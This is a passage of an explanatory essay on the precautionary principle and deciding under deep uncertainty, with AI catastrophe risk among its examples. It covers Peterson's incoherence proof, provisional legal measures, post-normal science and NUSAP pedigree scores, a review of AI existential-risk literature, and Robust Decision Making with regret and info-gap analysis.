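Sunstein's objection holds in the first row, where the rule excludes everything. In the other two rows the rule allows a precaution, so Steel has shown that the principle need not contradict itself. But the result depends heavily on H. Two governments with the same evidence could set H at 55 and 65, and one would ban the technology while the other licensed it. Steel wants people to adjust the parts of the principle to each case, but those adjustments may settle the dispute before the tests begin.

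### Peterson's proof

The philosopher Martin Peterson once defended the precautionary principle. In *Five charges against the precautionary principle* (2002), Sandin, Peterson and colleagues argued that it was no vaguer than other decision principles and that people could make it precise through elaboration and practice. Four years later, Peterson published a proof that precise versions of the principle conflict with other requirements of rational choice.

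Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, sets out the strongest form of the proof, which combines four premises:

1. **Precaution.** If two options could lead to equally bad catastrophes, and neither chance is negligible, people should prefer the option for which the chance is sufficiently lower.
2. **Trade-offs.** If the odds of a very good outcome get worse, some reduction in the chance of catastrophe would exactly make up for it. Peterson calls this the Archimedean condition.
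3. **Dominance.** People should never prefer an option to another that does at least as well whatever happens.
4. **Order.** People can rank all the options consistently.

In a hypothetical choice, option A has a 1% chance of catastrophe, while option B has a 2% chance but much better odds of a large benefit. If 2% counts as sufficiently higher than 1%, the first premise requires people to choose A, however good B's other outcomes are. The second premise implies that in some cases like this, B's better odds of a benefit make it just as acceptable as A, so people cannot consistently accept both premises.

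Boyer-Kassem accepts the logic of Peterson's argument but disputes its premises. Peterson assumes that people can list the possible outcomes, but many supporters of the precautionary principle think it matters most under ignorance, when the list is incomplete. Boyer-Kassem also argues that the trade-off premise contradicts the basic idea of precaution, that some outcomes are too terrible for benefits to offset, so anyone who holds that idea would reject the premise from the start.

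Boyer-Kassem's third objection is that Peterson's rule, as worded, covers only the most likely route to catastrophe. Suppose engineers can repair a leaking nuclear plant in two ways. The first method would kill the repair team in one situation, which has a 10% chance. The second would kill them in any of five situations, each with a 5% chance. The second method is two and a half times as dangerous, with a 25% total chance of killing the team, but under Peterson's rule the engineers should choose it because 5% is less than 10%. Boyer-Kassem, whose original example has no numbers, concludes that no supporter of precaution would accept such a rule.

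Peterson replied in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2017) that he could answer every objection, and Boyer-Kassem maintained in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent* (2017) that Peterson had not. Stewart showed in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (2025) that the conflict survives with much weaker premises. His version drops the dominance and order premises, and it allows for likelihoods that people cannot compare and values that they cannot place on one scale. It requires only precaution and a single pair of options in which the one with the sufficiently higher chance of catastrophe is still acceptable. Stewart doubts that anyone can apply the principle under ignorance without at least a provisional list of outcomes.

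Stewart's result makes it hard to blame the contradiction on Peterson's technical assumptions. Supporters of strict precaution can still be consistent if they deny that such a pair exists. They would then have to refuse any increase in the chance of catastrophe that they consider more than negligible, however large the benefit. Few governments behave this way, and the Rio wording, which refers to cost-effective measures, does not require them to.

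Stewart explores how people who want both precaution and trade-offs can apply them in turn. They first keep every option that has the best expected result on at least one reasonable set of probabilities, then use a cautious rule to choose among those. In the example, where the chance of ruin again ranges from 1% to 20%, unrestricted use and licensing are each best on part of the range. The ban is never best, so it is eliminated. If the cautious rule is to minimise the worst loss, the government chooses licensing, whose worst loss is 60, compared with 100 for unrestricted use. The ban would become an option again if someone could reasonably put the chance of ruin above about 48%.

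### When estimates straddle the threshold

Almost all supporters and critics of the precautionary principle agree that a threat warrants precaution only if it is a realistic possibility, according to Hopster, a philosopher who defends a version of the principle for climate decisions. The difficulty is deciding which threats are realistic.

Requiring precautions once the probability of harm passes a threshold can fail when that probability is uncertain. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (McClelland, 2026) explains this problem for a rule that would protect AI systems once the probability that they can suffer passes some threshold. Any estimate of that probability has a wide margin of error, so people often cannot tell whether a system has passed the threshold. The same could happen with a catastrophic technology. If precautions begin at a 1% chance of disaster, and experts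 can only say that the chance is between 0.2% and 5%, no one can tell whether the rule requires precautions.

A government could act whenever the top of the range passes the threshold. This rule gives a clear answer, but experts tend to give wider ranges when they know less, so the least understood technologies would face the most restrictions. Some supporters would welcome that result, and some AI developers already add safeguards when their tests cannot rule out a danger. The rule would also produce more false alarms, and how much that matters depends partly on how often past warnings proved mistaken. A government could instead increase precautions gradually as the estimate rises, so that a small error near the threshold would not switch the outcome between no restriction and a full one. Officials would still have to choose which figure in the range to use.

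McClelland suggests that researchers ask whether an AI system has states that would feel good or bad if it were conscious, which is easier than establishing whether it is conscious. If it has no such states, it cannot suffer, whether or not it is conscious. Taleb and colleagues similarly ask whether a harm could spread through a whole system, which they believe scientists can determine without calculating the harm's probability. Such questions help most when the answer is no. If the answer is yes, officials know that a disaster is possible, but they still have to decide how much to give up to prevent it.

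### Provisional measures in law

Lawmakers have partly avoided these problems by making precautions temporary. The World Trade Organization (WTO) does so in its Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures, which covers food safety and animal and plant health. Under Article 5.7, a member country may provisionally restrict a product based on the available information when the scientific evidence is insufficient. The country must then seek the additional information needed to assess the risk more objectively, and must review the restriction within a reasonable time.

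The European Union has a similar rule in Article 7 of Regulation 178/2002, its general food law. Authorities must first assess the available information and identify a possible harmful effect on health. If scientific uncertainty remains, they may adopt provisional measures until they have the information for a fuller assessment. The measures must be proportionate and restrict trade no more than necessary, taking technical and economic feasibility into account. Here too, authorities must review them within a reasonable period, which depends on the nature of the risk and the kind of information needed to resolve the uncertainty.

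Both rules let officials act before harm is proven but require them to reconsider. A mistaken restriction should therefore do less harm than it would if it were permanent, provided that someone gathers the evidence and carries out the review. Neither rule sets a fixed deadline, so a provisional measure can last for years if the evidence is slow to arrive.

Courts have given governments some freedom in judging disputed or inconclusive evidence. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) cites two disputes in which the WTO's Appellate Body considered minority scientific opinion. In a 1998 case about hormones in meat, it accepted that governments may act in good faith on a divergent view from qualified and respected sources. In a 2001 asbestos case, it ruled that a country setting health policy need not automatically follow the majority scientific opinion. The Court of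 Justice of the European Union has also allowed restrictions when studies are inconclusive, as long as the restrictions are objective and do not discriminate.

### Must states take precautions against AI?

These rules mostly permit precautions, but Druzin and colleagues argue that international law already requires states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They contend that the precautionary principle now extends beyond the environment, and that the concern of many AI experts is enough to establish a threat of serious or irreversible damage. They also connect the principle to the right to life, which international bodies already monitor and people can invoke before human rights courts.

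The claim that precaution can be a duty rests partly on a 2011 advisory opinion about deep-sea mining, in which the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea found that states must take precautions when the evidence is insufficient but there are plausible indications of risk. Under the right to life, the UN Human Rights Committee requires states to address reasonably foreseeable threats, and in 2022 it considered dangers from sea-level rise 10 to 15 years ahead. The European Court of Human Rights has also required states to license and supervise dangerous activities, such as a waste site and a reservoir near people's homes.

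Druzin and colleagues also report rulings less favourable to the precautionary principle. In the hormones case, the WTO's Appellate Body said that the principle still had no authoritative formulation outside environmental law. A WTO panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as a principle of general or customary international law. In 2010 the International Court of Justice declined to infer that a precautionary approach shifted the burden of proof. In some right-to-life cases, the European Court of Human Rights has required a real and immediate risk.

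The argument is therefore plausible as a proposal for how the law could develop, but weaker as an account of what the law already requires. None of these rulings concerned AI, and the right-to-life cases mostly involved familiar hazards, such as floods and industrial accidents. Critics such as the legal scholar John McGinnis also object to regulation itself. McGinnis thinks AI's benefits are certain while its existential risks are disputed, and that regulators should wait until they know more. Druzin and colleagues reply that even Sunstein, whose work such critics cite, supports an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for potentially catastrophic risks that nobody can assign probabilities to. They do not say what form regulation should take, so either licensing or a ban might satisfy the duty they describe.

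The Statement on Superintelligence, which the non-profit Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, is more specific about the remedy. Its signatories, who include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. They want the prohibition to remain until two conditions are met:

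1. There is broad scientific consensus that the development will be safe and controllable.
2. There is strong public support for it.

An open letter in March 2023 asked for a six-month pause in the development of more powerful AI, but no pause followed. The 2025 statement sets conditions for lifting its prohibition instead of a time limit. The prohibition would cover only some AI, so many of the benefits of existing systems would remain available. Even so, it would be hard to show that the prohibition meets Gardiner's conditions, because the benefits forgone could be large and a single developer who evaded it might still cause the catastrophe.

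The second condition also requires more than evidence of safety. The public could accept that superintelligence was controllable and still not want it, and the prohibition would then stay in place.

The proposed prohibition resembles a provisional measure because it could end, but the statement includes no duty to seek evidence, no schedule for review and no procedure for deciding when scientists have reached a consensus. The lack of a duty to seek evidence may matter most. If researchers must build systems close to superintelligence to learn whether it is controllable, a prohibition that covered those systems would also prevent them from gathering the evidence needed to lift it.

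## Post-normal science and the wider review of evidence

The Statement on Superintelligence calls for scientific consensus and public support, but leaves open which scientists should judge the evidence and what the public should hear before deciding. Expected-loss calculations and precautionary rules also don't specify who should choose which harms to count or decide whether the evidence is good enough. In practice, specialists usually do both. Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz, two philosophers of science, argue that for some problems, specialists should not make these decisions alone.

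Funtowicz and Ravetz (1993) gave post-normal science its best-known form in *Science for the Post-Normal Age*. They had earlier called the approach "total environmental assessment", according to Kovacic and Biggeri's editorial for the paper's thirtieth anniversary. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Post-Normal Science*, they meant the newer name as an inversion of "normal science", Thomas Kuhn's term for routine puzzle-solving within an accepted framework. Researchers doing normal science rarely have to discuss values or question the foundations of their field.

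### Four conditions and three zones

Funtowicz and Ravetz call an issue post-normal when facts are uncertain, values are disputed, stakes are high and decisions are urgent. One of their examples is planning for sea-level rise. Every step from emissions to climate to flooding is uncertain, yet governments would have to start rebuilding and resettlement long before the worst floods, and ask people for large sacrifices. Funtowicz and Ravetz expect people's agreement to these sacrifices to depend more on their values than on a forecast that scientists may revise, which reverses the usual idea that facts are hard and values soft.

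They also draw a diagram with the uncertainty of the system on the horizontal axis and the decision stakes on the vertical. Decision stakes include the costs, benefits and value commitments of everyone involved. Three zones spread outwards from the corner where both are low.

| Zone | Uncertainty | Decision stakes | Who judges the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied science | Technical: standard methods can handle it | Low and simple | Other researchers and users |
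| Professional consultancy | Methodological: experts must judge how reliable their theories and data are | A client's complex purposes | Other professionals and clients |
| Post-normal science | Close to ignorance, or about ethics | Conflicting purposes | Everyone with a stake |

Testing drinking water for lead is applied science. Planning a difficult surgery is closer to professional consultancy, because patients differ and no routine covers every case. Patients can ask for a second opinion without doubting the first surgeon's competence. Similarly, Funtowicz and Ravetz think it is unrealistic to expect two safety engineers to produce the same hazard analysis of a complex plant.

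Major technological hazards belong in the outermost zone, where a wider group helps to set the questions and evaluate the answers. Chemists still take measurements and engineers still use their judgement, since Funtowicz and Ravetz want to add to established expertise, not replace it.

An issue can move between zones as people learn more. Debate over lead in petrol eventually produced a consensus that the health hazard was unacceptable, although the environmental and medical evidence was still inconclusive. Experts' estimates of the danger from dioxin kept rising and falling. Funtowicz and Ravetz thought policymakers would do better to admit that uncertainty than to trust the latest estimate.

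### Good enough for the decision

In normal science, researchers ask whether a claim is true. For post-normal problems, Funtowicz and Ravetz put more weight on its quality, meaning whether it is good enough for the decision at hand.

Whether a figure is true is a separate question from whether it is good enough for a particular use. Suppose a factory's emissions average 20 units over a year, well below a limit of 50, but reach 400 on a few nights. The average is true and may be good enough for national pollution statistics, but not for deciding whether a child with asthma can safely live next door. A very rough estimate, on the other hand, may be good enough to justify a cheap inspection if the inspection would be worthwhile even at the bottom of the estimated range.

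Truth still matters on this view, because a false claim is rarely a sound basis for a decision. But when nobody can establish the truth in time, reviewers can check how analysts arrived at a figure and whether it suits its purpose. Funtowicz and Ravetz were especially worried about computer models whose inputs are experts' guesses. Modellers may be able to compare the results only with the output of other untestable models.

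Standard statistics do not solve the problem of thin evidence. Funtowicz and Ravetz quote J. C. Bailar, who thought that the random variation measured by p-values and confidence intervals was often small compared with the other uncertainties in large policy problems. Researchers also tend to set their tests' error rates by convention. With a catastrophic technology, setting those rates means deciding how many false alarms to accept to avoid missing a danger, and statisticians have no special authority to decide that for everyone else.

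### Why include outsiders?

Funtowicz and Ravetz start from the way people already check scientific work. Researchers who review a paper in their own field mostly judge the process, because they can infer what a report leaves unsaid. Once a result has a practical use, its users judge the product, and they need no scientific training to see when it fails. A professional's clients judge whether the work serves their purposes. A hazardous technology affects many people whose purposes conflict, so Funtowicz and Ravetz extend the peer community to all of them. This extended peer community can include specialists from other disciplines, people living with the hazard, journalists, lawyers and pressure groups.

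These reviewers can contribute what Funtowicz and Ravetz call "extended facts", such as anecdotes, informal surveys, and official information released unofficially. For example, local residents were the first to notice a pattern in the vague symptoms of Lyme disease, a previously unknown disease carried by ticks. One resident's story would have been weak evidence, but a cluster of similar stories could show researchers where to look.

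People who live near a hazard may know which data are relevant, and they have a strong motive to check official reassurances. They may also lack theoretical knowledge and favour their own interests. Funtowicz and Ravetz reply that experts lack practical knowledge and may not notice their own biases. Their argument is based on the quality of the evidence, and explicitly not on a general wish for more democracy.

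The argument from local knowledge is weaker for some catastrophic technologies. For example, nobody has experience of the early signs of a particle collider disaster. Nurses and electricity grid operators may know little about how a frontier AI model could become dangerous, but they could tell assessors how long a hospital or a grid would keep working if staff had to switch the AI off. Specialists have no special authority over which losses to count, even when outsiders have no relevant experience.

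Wider review also creates problems. As people with AIDS gained a say in research, scientists found it harder to run double-blind trials in which some patients received no treatment. Funtowicz and Ravetz acknowledge that some participants treat scientists as hired guns or refuse to consider evidence against their own side. They regard maintaining quality under these conditions as a major task for the future. They chose their cases to illustrate the argument, so the cases cannot show how often wider review improves an assessment.

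Organisers have tried several formats, which give participants differing amounts of power. EnvJustice's *Post-normal science* (2013) lists citizens' juries, focus groups and consensus conferences. A citizens' jury typically questions witnesses and reaches its own conclusions, while a focus group may only supply opinions for the organisers to interpret. The sociologist Peter Weingart, a critic of post-normal science, has described how similar ideas spread from universities into government. His *How Robust Is "Socially Robust Knowledge"?* (2019) cites the European Union's 2001 guidelines on the accountability, plurality and integrity of the expertise that the Commission uses. Officials could meet a demand for plurality by consulting a wider range of experts, without involving anyone the decision affects.

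### Recording the quality of a number

Funtowicz and Ravetz also developed a notation, NUSAP, for showing how good a number is. The letters stand for numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. According to PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, the statistical approach deals with inexactness, while assessment and pedigree extend it to unreliability and ignorance.

Suppose researchers survey AI experts about the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, and the median answer is 5%. The full entry might be:

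| Part | What it records | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Numeral | The figure | 5 |
| Unit | What the figure measures | Percentage chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 |
| Spread | How much the figure could vary | Most answers lie between 1% and 20% |
| Assessment | A judgement of its reliability | Low |
| Pedigree | How people produced it | 5 out of 16 |

To get the pedigree, reviewers score the figure from 0 to 4 on each of four criteria:

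| Criterion | Score | Reason |
|---|---:|---|
| Theory | 1 | Rival accounts of how a catastrophe would happen, none well tested |
| Data | 1 | Opinions and indirect evidence, with no record of such catastrophes |
| Method | 1 | One questionnaire, with no discussion and no check on respondents' accuracy |
| Acceptance by peers | 2 | Researchers disagree about whether to use the figure |

Now suppose engineers have tested a type of pump thousands of times and found that it fails to start in 5% of tests. Reviewers might score that figure 4, 4, 4 and 3, or 15 out of 16. An official who sees the pedigrees alongside the two identical percentages can tell that further tests are unlikely to change the pump figure much, whereas a new argument or a differently worded question could change the survey figure a lot. The separate scores also help the official decide what to improve. A structured method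 such as the IDEA protocol could raise the method score fairly quickly, but no survey can make up for the lack of past catastrophes to study.

In the example with three futures, if the official takes the survey's 5% as the chance of ruin and gives the manageable future a 9% chance, unrestricted use looks better, with an expected loss of 8.6 compared with about 13 for licensing. But licensing does better if the chance of ruin is above 14%, and that figure is within the range of the experts' answers. The official could reasonably disregard a figure that high if the 5% came from thousands of tests, but a survey with a pedigree of 5 out of 16 does not settle the matter.

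When a 5% estimate of catastrophe has a low pedigree score, the true chance could be higher or lower, so the score is no reason to round the estimate down to zero.

The total also hides differences between figures. Scores of 4, 1, 0 and 0 would also add up to 5, but they would describe a figure with excellent theory behind it and little other support. The step from 0 to 1 may also matter more than the step from 3 to 4. Reporting all four scores avoids some of these problems. The scores are still judgements, and a sceptic might give the survey 0 for theory where an AI safety researcher would give it 2. But they would then know that they disagreed about the theory, which they might not learn by arguing over the 5%.

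Analysts can also grade each input to a calculation and carry the grades through to the result. In Murray and colleagues' cybersecurity models, they could use pedigree scores to separate the human experts' estimates from the simulated ones. In *Combining Quantitative and Qualitative Measures of Uncertainty in Model‐Based Environmental Assessment*, van der Sluijs, Craye and colleagues (2005) reported four case studies of NUSAP and found that analysts could use it for complex models as well as simple calculations, and for a model's assumptions as well as its inputs. Funtowicz and Ravetz were among the co-authors, so this was not an independent test. They also helped to write the official Dutch guidance. *RIVM/MNP Guidance for Uncertainty Assessment and Communication* (van der Sluijs, Risbey and colleagues, 2003) sets out that guidance in detail, alongside a short checklist and a catalogue of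 tools.

### Whose futures, and whose losses?

An extended peer community could also question the loss table. Whoever drew it up chose three futures that differ only in how dangerous the technology turns out to be. A trade union might add a future in which the technology works as intended but a few companies use it to dominate everyone else. A hospital might add one in which a ban leaves it without a treatment during a pandemic. Wider review can add these futures because somebody has already thought of them, but it cannot be relied on to find a danger that nobody has imagined.

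Each entry in the table also combines losses to different people. Licensing a harmless technology causes a loss of 10, which might be lower profits for developers or longer waits for patients. Unrestricted use of a manageable technology causes a loss of 40, which might fall lightly on a whole country or heavily on a few towns.

These differences can change the decision even if everyone accepts the same probabilities. Suppose that all the losses under unrestricted use are damage, while under licensing, delay removes 10 points of benefits in every future and the rest of the loss (0, 5 or 50 points) is damage. With probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, unrestricted use has an expected loss of 4.6 points, all damage. Licensing has an expected loss of 10 points of benefits and 0.95 points of damage. Unrestricted use is better if a point of damage counts the same as a point of lost benefits, but licensing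 is better if damage counts more than about 2.7 times as much.

People living near the technology might well want to give damage three times the weight of the other kind of loss, while its developers might prefer equal weights. An analyst who adds the two losses together has used the developers' weights, perhaps without noticing.

### Is it new, neutral and clear enough?

Weingart objected in 1997 that post-normal science contains no new theory of knowledge and repeats an earlier German debate about whether social goals can direct a science once its basic theories are mature. *We Are Not Witnesses to a New Scientific Revolution* (2011) also argues that it is implausible that science was mainly of one type from the early modern era until about fifty years ago and then changed into another. Funtowicz and Ravetz's own examples partly support this criticism, since they describe Galileo's astronomy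 and Darwin's *Origin of Species* as work with extreme uncertainty and stakes.

They could drop the claim about a new era and keep their practical advice. They already present wider review as a continuation of applied science and professional consultancy, and an official can decide whether to consult grid operators without knowing whether the philosophy is original. Some critics add that the four conditions describe the circumstances of a decision and have no bearing on scientific method. This is partly true. Urgency doesn't change how a chemist should calibrate an instrument, but it can change which measurements are worth making and how much error people can tolerate.

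Jörg Friedrichs raised a more practical worry by comparing climate science with research on energy supplies. He argued that extending the peer community had turned climate scientists into "stealth advocates", who promote policies while seeming only to report evidence. Energy researchers had not taken up post-normal science, and in his view they kept their reputation for neutrality. However, the comparison cannot show that extending the peer community caused the difference, because climate research also became a much larger political issue, which might have damaged its reputation anyway.

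Funtowicz and Ravetz could reply that they want scientists to make their values explicit, so a covert advocate is ignoring their advice. That is fair, but scientists who work closely with campaigners may still find it harder to report results that hurt the campaign. Reviewers could reduce this risk by stating what they think the evidence supports before they discuss what the government should do.

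A more serious problem is that the conditions are vague. Funtowicz and Ravetz do not say how uncertain the facts must be or how high the stakes, and their diagram has no units. Their verbal description joins the four conditions with "and", but on the diagram an issue is post-normal if *either* the uncertainty or the stakes are high. For example, a dam that engineers understand well but that would flood a valley where people live is post-normal on the diagram because the stakes are high, yet it may not meet the condition that the facts are uncertain.

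People can exploit this vagueness. A company could call its product routine to keep outsiders away from its safety tests, and opponents of a well-studied vaccine could call it post-normal to reopen settled questions. The concept's purpose is also ambiguous. Farrell (2010), in *Snow White and the Wicked Problems of the West*, examines the line between using it to describe certain policy problems and using it to prescribe how people should handle them. Evidence that a problem fits the description would not by itself show that wider review is the right response.

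It helps to apply the conditions to each part of a decision instead of to a whole technology. For a nuclear power station, specialists could keep responsibility for pump failure rates, which have a good pedigree, while a wider group considered how to weigh the waste left to later generations. People would still disagree about borderline cases, but they could open parts of the safety analysis to outsiders without opening all of it.

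### Artificial intelligence as a post-normal problem

Maciej Kuziemski argued in *A Precautionary Approach to Artificial Intelligence* (Project Syndicate, 2018) that AI meets all four conditions and that policymakers could not wait for science to catch up. He divided researchers into "singularitarians", who generally think that AI threatens humanity's existence but that its benefits outweigh its harms, and "presentists", who study matters such as fairness and employment. Neither group's research convinced him. He cited an *MIT Technology Review* comparison of 19 major studies, in which forecasts of jobs destroyed worldwide ranged from 1.8 million to two billion.

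The highest forecast was more than a thousand times the lowest. Some of that gap may reflect different periods or definitions, so it probably overstates how much the forecasters disagreed. Kuziemski's division of researchers is also out of date. Hinton and Bengio, who take the existential threat seriously, signed a call to prohibit superintelligence, so they evidently do not think its benefits outweigh the danger under present conditions. His case for treating AI as post-normal is easier to defend, because frontier AI still involves deep uncertainty about facts and values.

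In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) similarly criticised existential risk studies, the academic study of human extinction and comparable disasters. They argued that the field's methods were not yet fit for purpose and might increase the danger. They listed several difficulties, including vague definitions, conflicting values, and the harm that exceptional measures against catastrophe could do.

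Cremer and Kemp mainly criticised what they called the techno-utopian approach. In the later book version, they explain that this approach defines existential risk by the loss of very large amounts of value, not by human extinction (Cremer and Kemp, 2024). It relies on utilitarianism (judging choices by total wellbeing), transhumanism (using technology to overcome human biological limits) and longtermism (giving great weight to the far future). Under this definition, a permanent halt to technological progress could be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died, while a disaster that killed billions might not be one if civilisation later recovered.

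The definition can determine the result of a calculation. In the example with three futures, a ban had the lowest expected loss if ruin was bad enough. Someone who counts trillions of possible future people could easily think ruin was that bad, while someone who counts only people alive today might not. Cremer and Kemp object that most people do not hold the values behind the techno-utopian approach, although researchers in the field often speak for humanity as a whole. They add that these values suit the interests of elites who contribute to the risks.

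An unrepresentative group can still be right, and the unpopularity of its probability estimates is not evidence against them. Cremer and Kemp's objection is stronger when the group is choosing which losses matter. Even then, majority opinion may be a poor guide, because people alive today could vote to neglect their descendants. Funtowicz and Ravetz count future generations among those with a stake, but future people cannot join a citizens' jury, and anyone who claims to speak for them will bring their own values.

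In a forum post also called *Democratising Risk*, Cremer wrote that the authors had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over disagreements about whether to publish the criticism. Some of those disagreements were about whether funders in the effective altruism movement would stop supporting the authors and their institutions. This is one side's account, and it doesn't show how common such pressure is. But reviewers who depend on the same funders as the people they review have a reason to stay quiet, so it would help to bring in reviewers with other sources of income.

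The field may also have overlooked relevant scholarship. *Endgame Philosophy* reports that a search for "existential risk" in JSTOR, a database of mainly humanities and social science research, found just over 100 results, compared with 66,809 for "human extinction" and 43,926 for "genocide". Many of those works may mention the terms only in passing, so the counts greatly overstate what a risk analyst could use. Still, historians of genocide might know things that computer scientists don't about how societies collapse or recover.

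### The 81-paper review

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, examined the assumptions behind academic work on existential risk from AI. They searched the Scopus and Web of Science databases in September 2024 and found 233 records, of which 45 were duplicates. They kept 110 papers after reading the abstracts and 81 after reading the full texts. At least two of the three authors read each of the 81.

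Many of the papers compared AI with humans, treating it as a rival, and a considerable share assumed properties such as consciousness or autonomy without showing how a system would acquire them. Almost none discussed what AI development depends on, such as chips, data, investment and politics. Among the exceptions, Thorstad argued that physical and economic limits would slow the growth of AI capabilities, and Leggett examined the power of large technology companies.

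Bareis and colleagues also found that estimates of probabilities and dates were very common. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, for example, speculated that AI agents built on language models could reduce the likelihood of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI to about 0.05%. Bareis and colleagues worry that such figures look objective and make their authors seem able to predict the future. A pedigree score would address much of this worry. Readers could still use the 0.05% in a calculation, but they would know how little theory and data supported it.

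The review ends with a checklist for judging claims about existential risk. Its questions include whether the people making a claim expect AI capabilities to grow exponentially, whether they consider who owns the infrastructure, and whether they or their organisations would benefit from drawing attention to the subject. The same questions apply to people who say that AI is safe, since they also make assumptions and have interests.

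Bareis and colleagues describe their findings less exactly than their selection process, using phrases such as "many papers" and "almost no contribution" rather than counts. They also did not check whether papers that dismiss the risk pay more attention to chips and politics. They acknowledge that their databases do not cover every view in the field, and much of the debate takes place in blogs, books and other work without peer review. The search ended in 2024, so the review does not cover evidence about more recent AI systems.

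Bareis and colleagues conclude that these scenarios are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible futures that policymakers should prioritise. Their evidence supports the narrower claim that many peer-reviewed arguments for existential risk from AI leave important steps unexamined. The conclusions of those arguments could still be true. To find out whether the unexamined steps hold, reviewers would need to examine the technical evidence with AI safety researchers as well as the social scientists whom Bareis and colleagues want to bring in.

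## Choosing options that hold up across many futures

Reviewers may examine all the evidence together and still disagree about the future. Supporters of decision making under deep uncertainty think people can often choose well without settling that disagreement. They start with the options, ask under what conditions each would fail, and look for one that does acceptably well in most plausible futures.

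In the example with three futures, if the manageable future has a 9% chance, licensing has the lowest expected loss whenever the chance of ruin is between about 14% and 48%. An official who puts the chance of ruin at 20% and a colleague who puts it at 40% can therefore both support licensing without agreeing on a forecast. They would have to keep arguing only if one of these boundaries lay between their estimates, as it would if they were 5% and 20%.

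Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, wants people to manage uncertainty through the actions they choose instead of relying on science to remove it. In his paper on the "Great Acceleration", the surge in human activity over the past 75 years, he argues more broadly that some transformation of society is now inevitable and is bound to surprise both experts and decision-makers. He recommends using several models, learning along the way, and working out robust options with the people involved, which he believes could also repair relations between experts and the public.

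### Starting from failure

Planners can start with a goal and work out which conditions would cause a plan to miss it, though they often start with a forecast and design options to suit it. *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* (Helgeson, 2018) illustrates the goal-first approach with a simplified study of Boston's water supply. The researchers set a goal that the reservoirs should have a 95% chance of fully meeting demand in any year. They then worked out which combinations of temperature and rainfall would make the existing reservoirs miss it. This gave them a line on a graph separating climates that were too dry from those that were wet enough.

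Climate scientists then only had to judge how likely the region's climate was to end up on the dry side of the line, which was much easier than forecasting it in detail. But "too dry" covers everything from a slight shortfall to empty reservoirs, so the planners lost information about how bad a failure would be. This is a serious drawback when assessing a catastrophic technology, where people most need to distinguish a bad failure from an irreversible one. Drawing a second line where the damage becomes permanent would recover some of that information.

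### Robust Decision Making

Researchers at RAND developed Robust Decision Making (RDM) to examine many uncertainties at once. It grew partly out of a dispute there about computer models of combat. In 1982, while a British task force was sailing to the Falkland Islands, sceptics challenged the modellers to predict the war. The modellers declined, saying their models were for insight, not prediction. Supporters of RDM think the sceptics asked the wrong question, because a model that cannot predict a war might still help a commander decide which ships to send.

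An RDM analysis has four main steps:

1. The people involved list the uncertainties, the options, the measures they will use to judge results, and the relationships that connect these, usually in the form of a computer model.
2. Analysts run the model for each option in hundreds or thousands of plausible futures.
3. They search the results for the conditions that best separate the futures where an option meets its goals from those where it fails.
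4. The group compares the trade-offs, revises the option to deal with its failures, and tests the new version.

Traditional scenario planners write two or three detailed stories about the future and plan for those. A computer search can find a damaging combination of conditions that nobody would have thought to write about.

*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2020) describes an early application of this approach by David Robalino and Robert Lempert, who asked whether governments should add subsidies for cleaner technology to a carbon tax. Their model had 30 uncertain inputs, including the future costs of energy technologies and the damage from climate change. A search algorithm selected 1,611 varied combinations of inputs. All of them reproduced the economic record from 1950 to 2000, but they projected mid-century emissions that differed by up to a factor of ten.

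Robalino and Lempert found that the combined policy could do better than a tax alone if businesses preferred different technologies and either the technologies became cheaper with wider use or businesses learned about them by adopting them. A government would still have to judge whether those conditions held, but it would not need to forecast the whole economy. The range of emissions also shows that fifty years of data had ruled out little. A modeller studying a technology that has never caused a disaster would have even less data.

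### Regret in the three futures

RDM analysts often compare options by their regret, the extra loss from a choice compared with the best choice for the future that occurs. In the example, the lowest possible loss is 0 in the harmless future, 15 in the manageable future and 20 in the ruinous future. Subtracting these from the losses in each column gives the regrets:

| Choice | Harmless | Manageable | Ruinous | Largest regret |
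|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Unrestricted use | 0 | 25 | 80 | 80 |
| Staged licensing | 10 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Ban | 50 | 25 | 0 | 50 |

A government that wants to keep its largest regret as small as possible would choose licensing. Decision theorists call this rule minimax regret.

The same table of losses has now led to three different choices. Minimising expected loss favoured unrestricted use when the chance of ruin was 1%, guarding against the worst loss favoured a ban, and comparing regret favours licensing. Licensing loses 60 in the ruinous future, but even the best choice loses 20 there, so only 40 of its loss was avoidable. The ban loses 50 in the harmless future, all of it avoidable because unrestricted use would have lost nothing.

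An RDM analyst might not stop there. Helgeson points out that many of these methods mainly help people structure a decision and may not include a rule for making it. Licensing has its largest regret in the ruinous future, so the group might look for ways to improve it there. Suppose licences required developers to build in a way to shut the technology down, and this cut the loss from licensing in the ruinous future to 40 but added 5 to its loss in each of the other futures. The largest regret from licensing would then fall from 40 to 20.

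### Info-gap analysis

Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer, developed info-gap analysis to measure how wrong an estimate can be before an option stops being acceptable. An analyst starts with a best estimate and draws a range around it, U(α), which widens as α increases. The analyst also sets the largest acceptable loss, L_max. If L(q, u) is the loss from option q when the true value is u, the robustness of the option is:

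robustness of q = the largest α for which L(q, u) ≤ L_max at every u in U(α)

In the example, suppose the best estimate of the chance of ruin is 1%, and the manageable future still has a 9% chance. The range U(α) contains every chance of ruin within α of 1%. The table shows how high the chance of ruin could get before each option's expected loss became unacceptable. An option's robustness is that figure minus 1%.

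| Largest acceptable expected loss | Unrestricted use | Staged licensing |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 15 | 11.4% | 9.1% |
| 20 | 16.4% | 19.1% |

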